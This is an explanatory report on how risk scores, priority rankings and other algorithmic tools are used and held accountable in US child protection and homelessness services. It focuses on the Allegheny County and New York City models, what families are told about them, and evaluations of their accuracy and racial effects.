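# Accountability for AI in child protection, housing and faith-based social services

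## What are these tools, and who is supposed to answer for them?

Social service organizations in the United States use software to help decide which families to investigate for child abuse or neglect, which homeless people to offer an apartment, and which foster home might suit which child. Some newer programs write or summarize caseworkers' notes. In most documented uses, the software advises a person, who makes the decision. The stakes are still high, because a county can take a child from a parent and a housing program can pass over someone who sleeps in a car. An operator is a public agency, charity or religious body that uses such a tool on people, or a contractor that does so for one of them. A vendor is the company, university or nonprofit that builds or supplies the tool. The question of accountability is who can make an operator or vendor explain what happened, and what the consequences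 are if the explanation is inadequate.

### From a hotline call to foster care

Suppose a teacher calls a child abuse hotline to report neglect because a boy comes to school hungry and sleeps in a motel room with his mother. Neglect accounted for 65.4 percent of child victims in 2024, and physical abuse for 15.7 percent, according to *The Nation's Children* (2026), a factsheet from the Child Welfare League of America (CWLA). Neglect is loosely defined, and poverty can look a lot like it. *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021), a survey by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes a mother who lost her housing when her college aid ran out. She moved with her nine-year-old daughter into a $50-a-night hotel, and then faced an investigation over alleged drug use and inadequate housing.

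A hotline worker first decides whether the agency will look into a call, a step called screening. According to Child Welfare Information Gateway, a federal information service, the worker screens a report in if there is enough information to suggest that an investigation is warranted. The worker may screen it out if there is too little information to follow up, or if the situation does not meet the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. Agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. They screened in 47.1 percent, down from 57.6 percent in 2017, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post analyzing the federal data.

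Screening is also where agencies most often use software. The older kind is a scored checklist that the worker fills in. San Diego County's *How we investigate child abuse cases* names one, Structured Decision Making, which staff there use to judge whether to investigate, whether the child is safe and how likely future harm is. The newer kind is a predictive risk model, which estimates how likely an event is, such as a child entering foster care. It needs no questionnaire because it uses records that the agency and sometimes other public bodies already hold. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has shown its hotline staff such a score since 2016.

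If the agency screens the teacher's call in, a social worker visits the family, talks to people close to it and gathers evidence. Some families get an "alternative response" instead, in which the agency assesses the family and offers services but makes no finding for or against the parent. In 2024 agencies confirmed 532,228 children as victims. A model can run during this stage too. Idaho's health department told StateScoop in December 2025, for the article *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, that the state's model has one module for intake, one that shows supervisors the risk scores and histories of open cases, and one that maps family relationships.

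When the agency believes the boy is unsafe at home, the case goes before a judge, sometimes after an emergency removal. A judge who agrees orders foster care or another placement outside the home, along with family visits and services the parents must complete, according to the Center for Justice Innovation (2022). Under most plans, foster care ends when the child goes home, is adopted or joins another permanent family. In *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that oversees this field, lists the points where it sees a use for prediction. They range from hotline screening through supervision of investigations and in-home cases to recruiting caregivers and matching them with children. The list does not include court decisions, but any use before a case reaches court can affect which families end up there.

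### From an intake interview to an apartment

A man who has lost his lease and is sleeping in his car can seek housing through a shelter, an outreach worker or a phone line, and all three lead to the same queue. Under this US system, called coordinated entry, the organizations serving homeless people in an area assess them in a standard way and rank them for scarce housing. The federal housing department requires it in communities that receive its main homelessness grants.

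A worker asks the man a fixed set of questions, typically about how long he has been homeless, his health, and his contact with hospitals and jails. The answers go into a shared database. Software may total them into a score, or a statistical model may compute a score from records that other agencies hold. The score, often along with other local priorities, sets his place on the list. When an apartment or a rent subsidy opens, staff work down the list from the top to find someone who meets that program's rules. Many people on such lists never get an offer. If staff do reach him, he must still produce his documents and often find a landlord willing to rent to him.

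A high score brings an investigator to the mother in the motel, but it may bring the man in the car a home. A mistaken low score can leave an abused child unnoticed or a sick man outdoors. Better prediction also doesn't add foster homes or housing. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier research in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* and noted that an accurate output doesn't necessarily lead to a service, because good foster homes and housing places are so scarce.

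### Four kinds of tool

Risk scores estimate the chance of a future event for a child, a family or a place. To build one, a developer lists characteristics that might matter and checks the agency's old case files to see which were associated with the outcome. The model then weighs those characteristics in each new case. Most of the tools in the ACLU survey score people, but a company called Predict-Align-Prevent scored locations in Richmond, Virginia, and counted being near motels and vacant housing as a risk feature.

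Priority rankings put people in order for something scarce. A rank depends on who else is on the list, so the man in the car can slip from tenth place to fortieth even if nothing in his own life changes. Many rankings start from a risk score, but the operator still has to decide whether the people at greatest risk should go first, or those who have waited longest, or those most likely to keep the apartment.

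A matching tool suggests which family should foster or adopt which child. The local outlet Focal News reported in *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) that Indiana has begun a three-year, $600,000 federal pilot to build such a tool while its pool of foster homes shrinks.

Text-writing tools draft, transcribe, summarize or search documents. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025) mentions one state with a chatbot that helps investigators find and interpret child welfare policy, and another that is introducing a tool to digitize handwritten contact notes. Iowa's human services department joined with Google in February 2026 to develop a child welfare information system that uses AI, according to Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026). These tools may not produce a score, but an error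 in case notes can affect the decisions of the supervisors, lawyers and judges who rely on them.

### What the numbers mean

A proxy target is the recorded event that a model predicts in place of the harm people care about. Nobody has a complete list of abused children, so developers use something that agencies do record, often removal from home. Samant and colleagues object that a removal does not prove maltreatment, and that it depends on the decisions of caseworkers and of people who report families, such as hospital staff. According to the *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*, a leaflet in favor of the models, the reason for using a proxy is practical: a target has to occur often enough for developers to measure it reliably, and deaths and serious injuries are better kept for checking the finished model. Confirmed abuse would also be a flawed target. In 2024, states' rates of confirmed victims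 ranged from 1.2 per 1,000 children in New Jersey to 15.4 in Maine, and Child Welfare Monitor doubts that children in Maine suffer more than ten times as much abuse and neglect. Some of that gap must come from differences in how agencies define, screen and confirm cases, and a model trained on such records would reproduce those differences.

A base rate is how common the predicted event is among everyone the tool scores. Confirmed victims made up 7.2 of every 1,000 American children in 2024, but 158 of every 1,000 children who received an investigation or alternative response. The detection rate is the share of real cases that the tool flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real.

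In an invented example, a tool flags 200 of 1,000 children in that second group, including 95 of the 158 confirmed victims. Its detection rate is 95/158, or 60 percent, and its precision is 95/200, just under half. It also wrongly flags 105 of the other 842 children, about 12.5 percent. If the tool were run on all children and these two error rates, 40 percent of victims missed and 12.5 percent of others wrongly flagged, stayed the same, then for every 100,000 children it would flag about 430 of the 720 victims and about 12,400 other children. Its precision would fall to roughly 3 percent, although it would be no worse at telling victims from other children.

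A threshold is the score or rank above which the operator flags a case or offers help. Lowering it catches more real cases but also sends investigators to more families where nothing is wrong. Statistics can describe this tradeoff but can't determine how many needless investigations one detected case is worth. In housing, the threshold depends largely on supply. If there are 50 apartments, the fifty-first person doesn't get one, whatever their score. An override is a worker's decision that differs from the tool's recommendation.

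### How many places use them

Counts of these tools usually start with the ACLU's 2021 survey, which drew on news reports, vendors' websites, public records, agencies' own plans and a questionnaire answered by 47 of the 54 ACLU affiliates. It found that agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C., had considered predictive tools in child welfare, and that agencies in at least 11 states were using them. The count left out checklists such as Structured Decision Making, which 34 states and D.C. used. The survey also recorded that in 2017 Illinois dropped a tool for flagging open cases because it did not seem to predict much, and that Alaska, Louisiana, Ohio and Oklahoma later dropped it too.

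No later national survey seems to have replaced this one, and the newer figures are partial. StateScoop reported that of 21 state and local agencies at a federal roundtable in December 2025, only four, from California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania, had counties using the models. That count covers only attendees and omits New York City, which the same article names as an adopter. *Recognize* (Brodsky, 2026), a report that argues for the tools, lists two Pennsylvania counties, several in Colorado, Los Angeles County and all of Idaho. In August 2026, StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* still referred to "only a handful" of agencies.

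The federal government is trying to change that. It has awarded roughly $600,000 each to Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Any state can also draw on an open-ended federal match for half of certain costs. All these counts cover prediction in child welfare. They leave out housing lists, where ranking is routine, and text-writing tools.

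### Who answers to whom

In everyday use, "accountability" can mean almost any kind of good behavior. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines it narrowly enough to test for, as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Those consequences can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, can expose bad management and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. For the tools in social services, the operator is the most important actor because it chose to use them on people.

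Openness alone fails this test. An agency that posts a description of its model online has informed the public, but no particular body has to examine the description or act on it. Consulting residents before a launch also fails, because Bovens counts it as participation in making a policy, which involves no judgment of conduct afterward.

Several parties are involved with each tool. The public agency holds the legal power over families or housing money, and it may pay a contractor, often a charity, to do the daily work. The vendor answers to whoever signed its contract, never to the family being scored. A regulator can inspect or license the service. A court can overrule the agency in an individual family's case, but it looks mainly at whether the child is safe and may have no reason to ask about a hotline score.

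Funders have more leverage than they might seem to. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) notes that private funders, including the Ballmer Group and the Gates Foundation, committed $8.5 million in 2025 to AI tools for access to public benefits. Under the federal terms in ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), ACF's Children's Bureau reviews and approves plans before work starts and then monitors the project. Grantees must explain how they will evaluate their thresholds and allow overrides, and ACF can demand corrective action. That makes ACF a real forum in Bovens's terms, but one with a stake in the projects, since it calls the grantees a "proving ground" for spreading predictive analytics nationally in the same notice.

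The field is under-regulated because its many rules cover the service or the worker but not the software. A foster home needs a license and a caseworker has a supervisor, but a model that influences both may need no outside approval. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) describes state rules on AI as a patchwork and finds that the most prominent state uses of AI are concentrated in social policy and welfare.

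The people with the most reason to complain are badly placed to start any of this. A parent cannot switch to another child protection agency, and a homeless person usually has to rely on a single housing list for the whole area. Confidentiality laws seal child protection files, and many states close the hearings. This protects children, but it also keeps reporters, researchers and other parents from noticing patterns. Lawyers are scarce. The US Supreme Court held in *Lassiter v. Department of Social Services* (1981) that the Constitution does not guarantee a lawyer to every poor parent who could permanently lose parental rights. Most states provide one anyway, but often only once a court case begins, well after the screening decision. People seeking housing generally have no right to a lawyer.

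Complaining to an agency is risky when it can remove a child or withhold a home. Accepting help can be risky too. Allegheny County acknowledges in its own guide to a program for newborns that contact with service providers may raise the chance of a report to child protection. Aislinn Conrad, a social work researcher at the University of Iowa and former child protection investigator, argues that families should learn why an algorithm flagged them and be able to contest the decision, Iowa Now reports. In 2021 Samant and colleagues found that agencies were not telling families when or how a tool had influenced a decision to investigate them.

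## How does a child-protection risk score work, and who is told about it?

Allegheny County and New York City both use predictive risk models in child protection, but at different stages. Allegheny's score, in use since August 2016, helps hotline staff decide whether to open an investigation. New York's, in use since May 2018, is used to select open investigations for an extra review. Allegheny has published the list of facts its score is based on but won't tell a family its score. New York has published far less about its model and withholds the scores even from the staff who do the reviews.

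### The Allegheny score

Suppose the teacher who reported the hungry boy in the motel had called the hotline in Pittsburgh. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. The teacher's would be a "general protective" report, a category that covers neglect, truancy, parents' drug use and similar risks. The county has discretion over these reports, so the Allegheny Family Screening Tool can change the outcome only for them. They made up about 82 percent of referrals after the county adopted the tool, according to *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), a summary from the county's Department of Human Services.

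The screener enters the children and adults involved into the case system, then clicks to produce the score. Staff have to run the tool before they decide. It scores every child in the household, including those nobody has described as victims. Some families get no score because the county has no information about them beyond details such as age and address. That was true of about 10 percent of incoming referrals in April 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

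The tool draws on a data warehouse that links records across county services. Version 2, which Allegheny County (2019) dates to December 2018, uses child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records. Version 1 also used cash welfare and food stamp records, but the county removed them because the incoming data no longer matched the data used to build the original model.

In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain how they built Version 2 of the tool. They took 45,801 records of children whom the county had investigated after reports made between April 2010 and July 2014. They attached 451 facts to each record, along with whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. They fitted the model to 70 percent of the records and kept the rest for testing. They used LASSO, a form of regression that drops facts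 that add little to the prediction, which left 126 of the 451. For a new child, the software looks up those 126 facts, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results to estimate the chance of removal. The training records exclude reports the county declined to investigate, so estimates for families like the ones in those reports are extrapolations.

The score predicts whether a court will order the child removed from home within two years. Version 1 also predicted whether a child whose case the county had screened out would be reported again, and staff saw whichever score was higher. The developers dropped the re-report prediction partly because custody disputes can produce many calls about the same complaint. They also noted that Black children are most overrepresented at the reporting stage. The county defends predicting removal because it considers that outcome "reasonably independent"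 of its own agency, since a judge orders it and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. But the judge sees only the families that the agency has investigated and brought to court.

The software converts each child's estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5 percent of the records used to set the scale, so a child who scores 20 ranks in the top 5 percent of reported children. In the test data, about 55 percent of referrals that included a child who scored 20 ended in a placement within two years. Staff see one score for the whole report, that of the highest-scoring child, so if a brother scores 12 and his sister 16, the screener sees 16.

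If the top score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screen displays "High-Risk Protocol" and an investigation follows unless a supervisor gives a written reason to stop it. If the top score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the screen displays "Low-Risk Protocol" and recommends no investigation. (ACLU of Florida gives the minimum age for the low-risk label as seven, so the county may have widened that rule since 2019.) According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, 24 percent of referrals fall under the high-risk rule and 4 percent under the low-risk one. For the remaining 72 percent, staff see the score on a bar that runs from green to red, with no recommendation.

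The top three scores are designed to cover only 15 percent of child records, but they trigger the high-risk rule in 24 percent of referrals. This is largely because the highest child's score is applied to the whole family, so a family with four children has four chances of a high score.

In the records kept back for testing, 47.6 percent of the referrals flagged by the high-risk rule led to a removal within two years (its precision), and the rule flagged 53.7 percent of all referrals that led to one (its detection rate). Another passage in the same document gives 43 and 55 percent. Out of 1,000 referrals, the rule would flag 238, of which about 113 would lead to a removal and 125 would not. It would miss another 98 that did lead to a removal. A more general measure of accuracy is how often a randomly chosen case that ended in removal has a higher score than one that did not. A coin toss would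 give 50 percent. The figure for Version 2 is 76 percent overall, 74 percent for Black children and 77 percent for others. For Version 1, the developers first published 77 to 78 percent, then found this was too high because some siblings had been split between the data used to build the model and the data used to test it. The county's corrected figure is 70 percent.

### Staff who disagree with the score

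Hotline staff often overrode Version 1. It labeled its highest scores "mandatory," yet supervisors sent only 61 percent of those referrals on to an investigation, and 31 percent of low-scoring ones. The county says that many of the high scorers were older children with long agency histories, and that the allegations did not sound like abuse or neglect to the screeners. Alex Jutca, who leads analytics at DHS, gave a similar example in Statecraft's *How to Fix Risk Assessment in Child Welfare* of a teenager who may be heading for juvenile probation but is not in danger at home. Investigating a low-scoring referral makes sense when the allegation is serious but the family has no worrying record.

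The Pulitzer Center's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), an Associated Press (AP) investigation, reports that when researchers criticized the score for flagging Black children disproportionately, county officials answered that social workers can always override it. But in its 2019 answers, the county treated frequent disagreement with the model as a shortfall. It wrote that the default rules had brought little extra agreement, and that it was considering a stronger approach for the highest and lowest scores. If it had taken that approach, overrides would have become a weaker safeguard.

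A score can also fail for reasons unrelated to its statistics. In late 2017, short-staffed screeners began sorting calls by how serious the allegation sounded before running the tool. Some reports in the "likely not serious" pile turned out a week or two later to have high scores. Managers had no monitoring that would have caught this, and the county, which has since added it, wrote that it was lucky to have noticed. The county also confirmed to AP that for more than two years, social workers sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low because of a glitch. Officials said they had fixed it.

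### What the county did before launch

Allegheny County began preparing in 2014 with a public call for proposals, which drew 15. Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist at Auckland University of Technology, led the winning team, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, a child welfare researcher then at the University of Southern California. Building and evaluating Version 1 cost $1,185,424, of which about $405,000 paid for two outside evaluations. The county held six meetings about the project, three to gather early comments from funders and other outside parties and three open meetings to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU. The hotline staff may have had less say, since Bruce Noel, who oversees the call screeners, told AP that his team did not have much input into development.

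The case for the tool rested on the county's past decisions. The researchers ran their first model on old records and found that staff had screened out one in four of the children it would have marked for investigation. Staff had also investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1 percent of those led to a placement within two years.

The county also commissioned an ethical review. *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017) assessed a plan to score families when someone calls the hotline, which the project had chosen over scoring children at birth. The reviewers found the tool ethically appropriate, mainly because they expected it to be more accurate than existing practice. The county calls their review independent. Tim Dare worked at the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill at the University of California, Berkeley, and the county's account lists both universities among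 the institutions whose researchers won the contract.

To check whether the score tracks harm as well as agency behavior, the developers compared it with records from the children's hospital that most local families use. These records are useful evidence because the hospital does not decide which children the county removes. The odds that a child would need treatment for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals, and 1.46 times as high for injuries classed as abusive. The link to abusive injuries was weaker for Black children, at 1.23, than for others, at 1.60. The developers also tested for cancer, which the score should not predict because abuse does not cause it. They found no clear link across all children, but among non-Black children the odds of a hospital visit for cancer were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk referral. The score may therefore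 partly reflect general differences in health or hospital use.

Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, confirms that staff still use the tool but doesn't give the version number. Version 2 is the latest for which the county has published a full method. The page says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years." An earlier version of the page referred to future involvement in child welfare, which is closer to what the documented model predicts. A parent who reads only the newer wording would not learn that "harm" here means a court's decision to remove a child.

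### The New York review list

New York's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses its risk model after an investigation has begun. On the tenth day of the investigation, software estimates for each child the likelihood that ACS will substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The case takes the score of its highest-scoring child. A quality assurance unit then reviews the highest-scoring cases for gaps in required documentation or practice and follows up with the field office.

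The model's target is closer to the harm people fear than removing a child from home is, and it leaves out neglect, where poverty is hardest to separate from mistreatment. But ACS investigators decide which allegations to substantiate, so the model still predicts the agency's own decisions.

During a review, a senior specialist may call an "action meeting" and direct investigators to take steps they might otherwise have skipped, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (May 2025). ACS says those steps can include interviews with relatives and others who know the family, referrals to services, and consultations with the agency's lawyers or clinical experts. The Markup based its account of the model on an internal technical audit that it obtained through a public records request. Ten months later, the city published its own description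 of the model in the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

| | The Markup, May 2025 | NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases | Cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child | Closed investigations from 2012 to 2022: 815,284 observations, plus 205,241 for testing |
| Facts used | 279 variables, including neighborhood, mother's age, siblings, caretaker's health, and the number and length of calls | Past and current child welfare involvement, from ACS records only; no list of variables |
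| Volume | 200 to 300 reviews a month | About 3,000 reviews a year, out of about 50,000 investigations |
| Who does not get the score | Families, their lawyers and caseworkers, who also do not learn of a flag | Reviewers and investigators |

The two accounts most likely describe successive models. The city reports that ACS updated the tool in 2025 and retrained it on new cases, because changes in policy and practice had made the older cases less useful for prediction. ACS also began scoring families on a track called CARES, which the model had not covered even as the track's share of cases grew. The Markup's training dates are therefore out of date for the current model but may still be correct for the earlier one. It is unclear whether the retrained model still uses the 279 variables. Restricting it to ACS records doesn't narrow the possibilities much, since an agency's own files can contain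 a family's address, a parent's diagnoses and a log of calls.

The threshold in New York depends on how many cases the review unit can handle. The unit takes the cases with the highest scores, up to about 3,000 a year, or 6 percent of investigations. It would review the same number if serious abuse across the city doubled or halved, and a smaller share if investigations rose without more staff. A high rank therefore means only that a case looks riskier than the others open at the time. Allegheny's high-risk threshold is a fixed score that doesn't change with the number of calls. For Version 1, the county chose the threshold to capture as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injuries from abuse.

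### How a family's past becomes a number

The Allegheny model uses many measures of past contact with the agency. They include how often someone reported the child in the previous 90, 365 and 548 days, how often the agency opened a case for people on the report, and how many times the child has been in placement. Reports count whether or not investigators confirmed them. An unfounded report drops out only when state rules require the county to erase it, after one year and 120 days. The Markup interviewed Jasmine Mitchell, a New York mother who blames one unfounded investigation on an ex-boyfriend and a second on a business partner. In a model that counts past contact, calls like those can raise a family's score even if the caller acted out of spite.

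The score uses average conditions in a family's neighborhood. The Allegheny list has indicators for areas with no measured poverty, a poverty rate between 10 and 20 percent, or a rate above 30 percent. Two mothers with the same history can therefore score differently because of their addresses. The earlier New York model used the borough, the zoning area and the community district.

Public services leave records that private services do not. The Allegheny model includes whether Medicaid or private insurance paid for the child's birth and whether a parent has any behavioral health history. The county's data cover publicly funded treatment, so they include a mother's therapy through a public program but not the therapy a richer mother pays for privately. Erin Dalton, who directs DHS, told AP that her team was considering adding private insurance data to capture more about middle- and upper-income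 families. Fortune (2023) reported that the US Justice Department had taken notice of civil rights complaints that the tool could discriminate against families with disabilities.

Using a service does not always raise a score. According to the county, benefits such as food stamps were associated with lower Version 1 scores for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families who did not receive them. A parent can't work out how a service affects a score from the published list of variables alone, because the county supplies the weights only on request.

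Allegheny left race out of the model because including it did not make the predictions more accurate. This is probably because other variables already carry much of the same information. If children in two neighborhoods suffer harm equally often, but schools and hospitals report families in one twice as often, a model that adds a point for each past report will give families there higher scores. If most of those families are Black, Black families will have higher scores on average even though no variable mentions race. In New York, people report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families, according to The Markup.

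Allegheny County acknowledges that some predictors may carry institutional bias, and gives criminal justice history as an example. Up to the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children scored 15 or higher, compared with 39 percent of white children, while 10 percent of Black children and 18 percent of white children scored 9 or lower.

A gap in scores between groups does not prove that the scores are wrong, since poverty and other hardships could expose some groups of children to more danger. Putnam-Hornstein argues that maltreatment differs by race and that algorithms can guard against workers' biases, and Rittenhouse (2026) finds that the Allegheny tool reduced racial disparities in screening and removals. Removing every variable that correlates with race would also mean dropping past reports as a predictor, which the county says predict later removal. But leaving out race does not show that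 a model is neutral. Testing for neutrality requires comparing the model's errors across groups, using a measure of harm that does not come from the agency.

### Who gets to see the score

In Allegheny, only the screener and the screening supervisor see the score. Under the 2019 rules, investigators and courts cannot see it. Keeping it from investigators makes sense, because someone who knows that a family scored 20 may read more into an untidy kitchen. The county said in 2019 that it would explore wider uses, such as giving the score to the managers who oversee investigations.

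Families and their lawyers may not see the score either. Robin Frank, who defends parents in Pittsburgh's family court, told AP that many people do not even know the tool exists. She recalled that when a judge demanded a family's score, the county resisted, arguing that the number should not influence the case. Dalton opposes giving parents their scores because she worries that it could discourage them from seeking services. She added that once a case is in court, both sides have lawyers and a judge weighs the evidence. Those safeguards apply to the decision to remove a child, but not to the earlier decision to investigate, which is the one the score influences. And if a mother would avoid treatment because it might affect her score, that is a reason to tell her before she decides. The county already stores the scores for quality checks and evaluations, so it could disclose them.

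In New York, ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers when the model flags a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, told The Markup that nothing in the files her office receives from ACS suggests the use of such a tool. A judge who relies on the same files would have no obvious way to learn of it. The public can read about the model in the city's annual report, which also lists five other ACS tools, including one that helps choose families for housing vouchers, but a mother cannot learn from the report whether her own case was among the 3,000. Reviewers do not see the score, but they work from a list of the highest-scoring cases, so they can infer that any family on it ranked near the top.

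In 2022, Oregon did not share scores from its statewide tool with families, but officials in Douglas County, Colorado, told AP that they would share theirs with families who asked. Larimer County, Colorado, which was testing a model based on Allegheny's, planned to go further. Thad Paul, a manager there, said it would be "unethical not to share the score with families," and that the county wanted to reduce the imbalance of power between parents and the agency.

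Larimer did go ahead with the model. FREOPP, a think tank that favors such tools, listed the county in June 2026 among those that had implemented one. No public account appears to establish whether families there now receive their scores. In a March 2023 AP story carried by ABC 17 News, a county spokeswoman said that the variables and weights were part of code developed in Auckland and that the county did not have "this level of detail." A caseworker who had only the score could tell a mother that her family scored 18, but not which parts of her history produced it or whether the records behind them were correct.

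## Do the scores make child-protection decisions better or fairer?

After Allegheny County introduced its score, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white families narrowed. In a randomized trial in Colorado, children had fewer hospital visits of the kinds linked to abuse and neglect when the workers handling their case could see a score. Both results favor the tools, but they are less certain than some early summaries suggested, and people who built the tools were involved in both studies.

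### Black and white families in Allegheny County

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares reports from before and after the county began using the tool in August 2016. It covers 79,725 general protective referrals, which staff may decline to investigate, made between January 2010 and September 2019. About half listed at least one Black child and were counted as Black referrals.

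Before the county adopted the tool, its investigation rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for referrals of Black children than for those of white children. Afterward the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Some of the original gap reflects differences between the cases, so the researchers also compared referrals with similar allegations, similar children and the same risk score, which they calculated retroactively for the older cases. Among these referrals, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and shrank by 3.1 points afterward.

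A gap like this can close because an agency investigates fewer Black families or because it investigates more white ones. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, which opposes these tools, objected to earlier claims of success in Pittsburgh, arguing that the county was "ensnaring more white children in the system instead of fewer children of color" (NCCPR, 2019). The newer figures mostly don't fit that description. Before any adjustment, the investigation rate fell by about 4 points for Black referrals and by less than 1 point for white ones. The objection is stronger for referrals that scored 18 to 20, the top of the scale. Investigations rose in that group, and the researchers' figures suggest that the additional families were disproportionately white.

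Removals from home followed a similar pattern. Referrals of Black children had been 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months, and that gap shrank by 1.9 points. Other changes in the county could have caused this, so the researchers used reports of abuse, where the score plays no part in the decision, as a comparison group. Relative to that group, the gap shrank by 1.7 points, or 48 percent. This result is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent.

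These effects are smaller than the ones the county publicized. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) relied on a 2023 draft of the same study when it reported that its tool had cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk referrals by 83 percent and the gap in removals by 73 percent. In the published study, the reductions are 65 percent and about half. The removal figures differ partly because the draft counted removals only among families the county had investigated.

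An agency could narrow the gap between Black and white families by making more mistakes about both, so Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of error. They counted a case as missed if staff screened it out but a child entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of white referrals and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of Black referrals. They counted an investigation as needless if no child was removed within six months. Needless investigations also fell slightly for both groups overall, but rose among the highest-scoring referrals.

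This evidence is partly circular, because the researchers judge the tool by removals, which are also what it predicts. They acknowledge that agencies and courts sometimes remove children wrongly, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens. They also found that, among children equally likely to enter foster care later if left at home, staff still investigated Black referrals about 6 to 7 percentage points more often, compared with 9 to 10 points before.

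The improvement seems to come more from the county's rule for high scores than from the scores. In the yearly figures, the overall screening gap narrowed sharply when the county introduced the tool, then widened again. The gap stayed narrower among referrals that scored 18 or more, which the county investigates by default. The researchers warn that a county that shows staff a score without such a rule may not get the same result.

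Stanford researchers had already evaluated the tool twice for the county. The first evaluation suggested that decisions had become more accurate, particularly for white families. However, it covered only 17 months of use and followed trends before and after the launch, a method that Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) calls less robust than a randomized trial.

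The second evaluation, which Allegheny County DHS summarized in 2023, compared about 31,000 children reported in 2015 and 2016, before the tool, with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. Among referrals that staff had discretion over, the share they investigated rose by 2 percentage points, with increases for high-risk children and decreases for low-risk ones. The racial gap shrank by 32 percent for investigations, 92 percent for cases opened for services and 100 percent for removals within six months. But the summary marks only the change in cases opened as statistically significant, so the change in removals could be chance. About a year of the later period also fell during the pandemic, when schools closed and teachers saw less of their students. Rittenhouse and colleagues stopped at September 2019 to avoid this problem.

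### A randomized trial in Colorado

A before-and-after study cannot easily rule out the effects of changes other than the tool. A randomized trial avoids this problem by selecting at random which families' cases come with a score. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report a trial they ran in a large Colorado county, which Allegheny's 2024 review identifies as Larimer. The trial lasted from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children.

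In that county, teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. After someone read the allegation aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. For households in the treatment group, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the household's highest score most prominent. It showed no score for households in the control group. Households reported again stayed in their original group. Teams didn't have to look at the score or follow it, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

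The trial measured harm with hospital records from across the state, which the agency does not produce and the model does not use. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into an index, including injuries, exposure to drugs and emergency visits that earlier care could have prevented. Children in the treatment group did better on this index by 0.05 standard deviations, a small difference that was barely statistically significant. They averaged about 0.13 injury admissions each, compared with 0.17 in the control group. This 21 percent difference fell just short of significance. About 0.6 percent of the treatment group were in the worst 1 percent of the index, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group, but the researchers had not registered this comparison in advance. Visits in which a doctor recorded maltreatment were too rare for the trial to detect a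 change. There was no clear effect on removals or repeat reports, but the trial was too small to detect even fairly large effects on removals.

With the score available, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent in the control group. Children whom the teams screened out also had less harm in later hospital records, although that result is statistically weaker. Teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the tool, but they chose different families when they had the score. Investigating the highest scorers doesn't explain these results, because the share of high scorers they investigated barely changed.

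Teams that could see a score wrote more in their notes about siblings, custody and recent changes. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by saving workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if decisions had followed the score alone, and concluded that workers with the score would do better, both in preventing harm and in treating groups equally.

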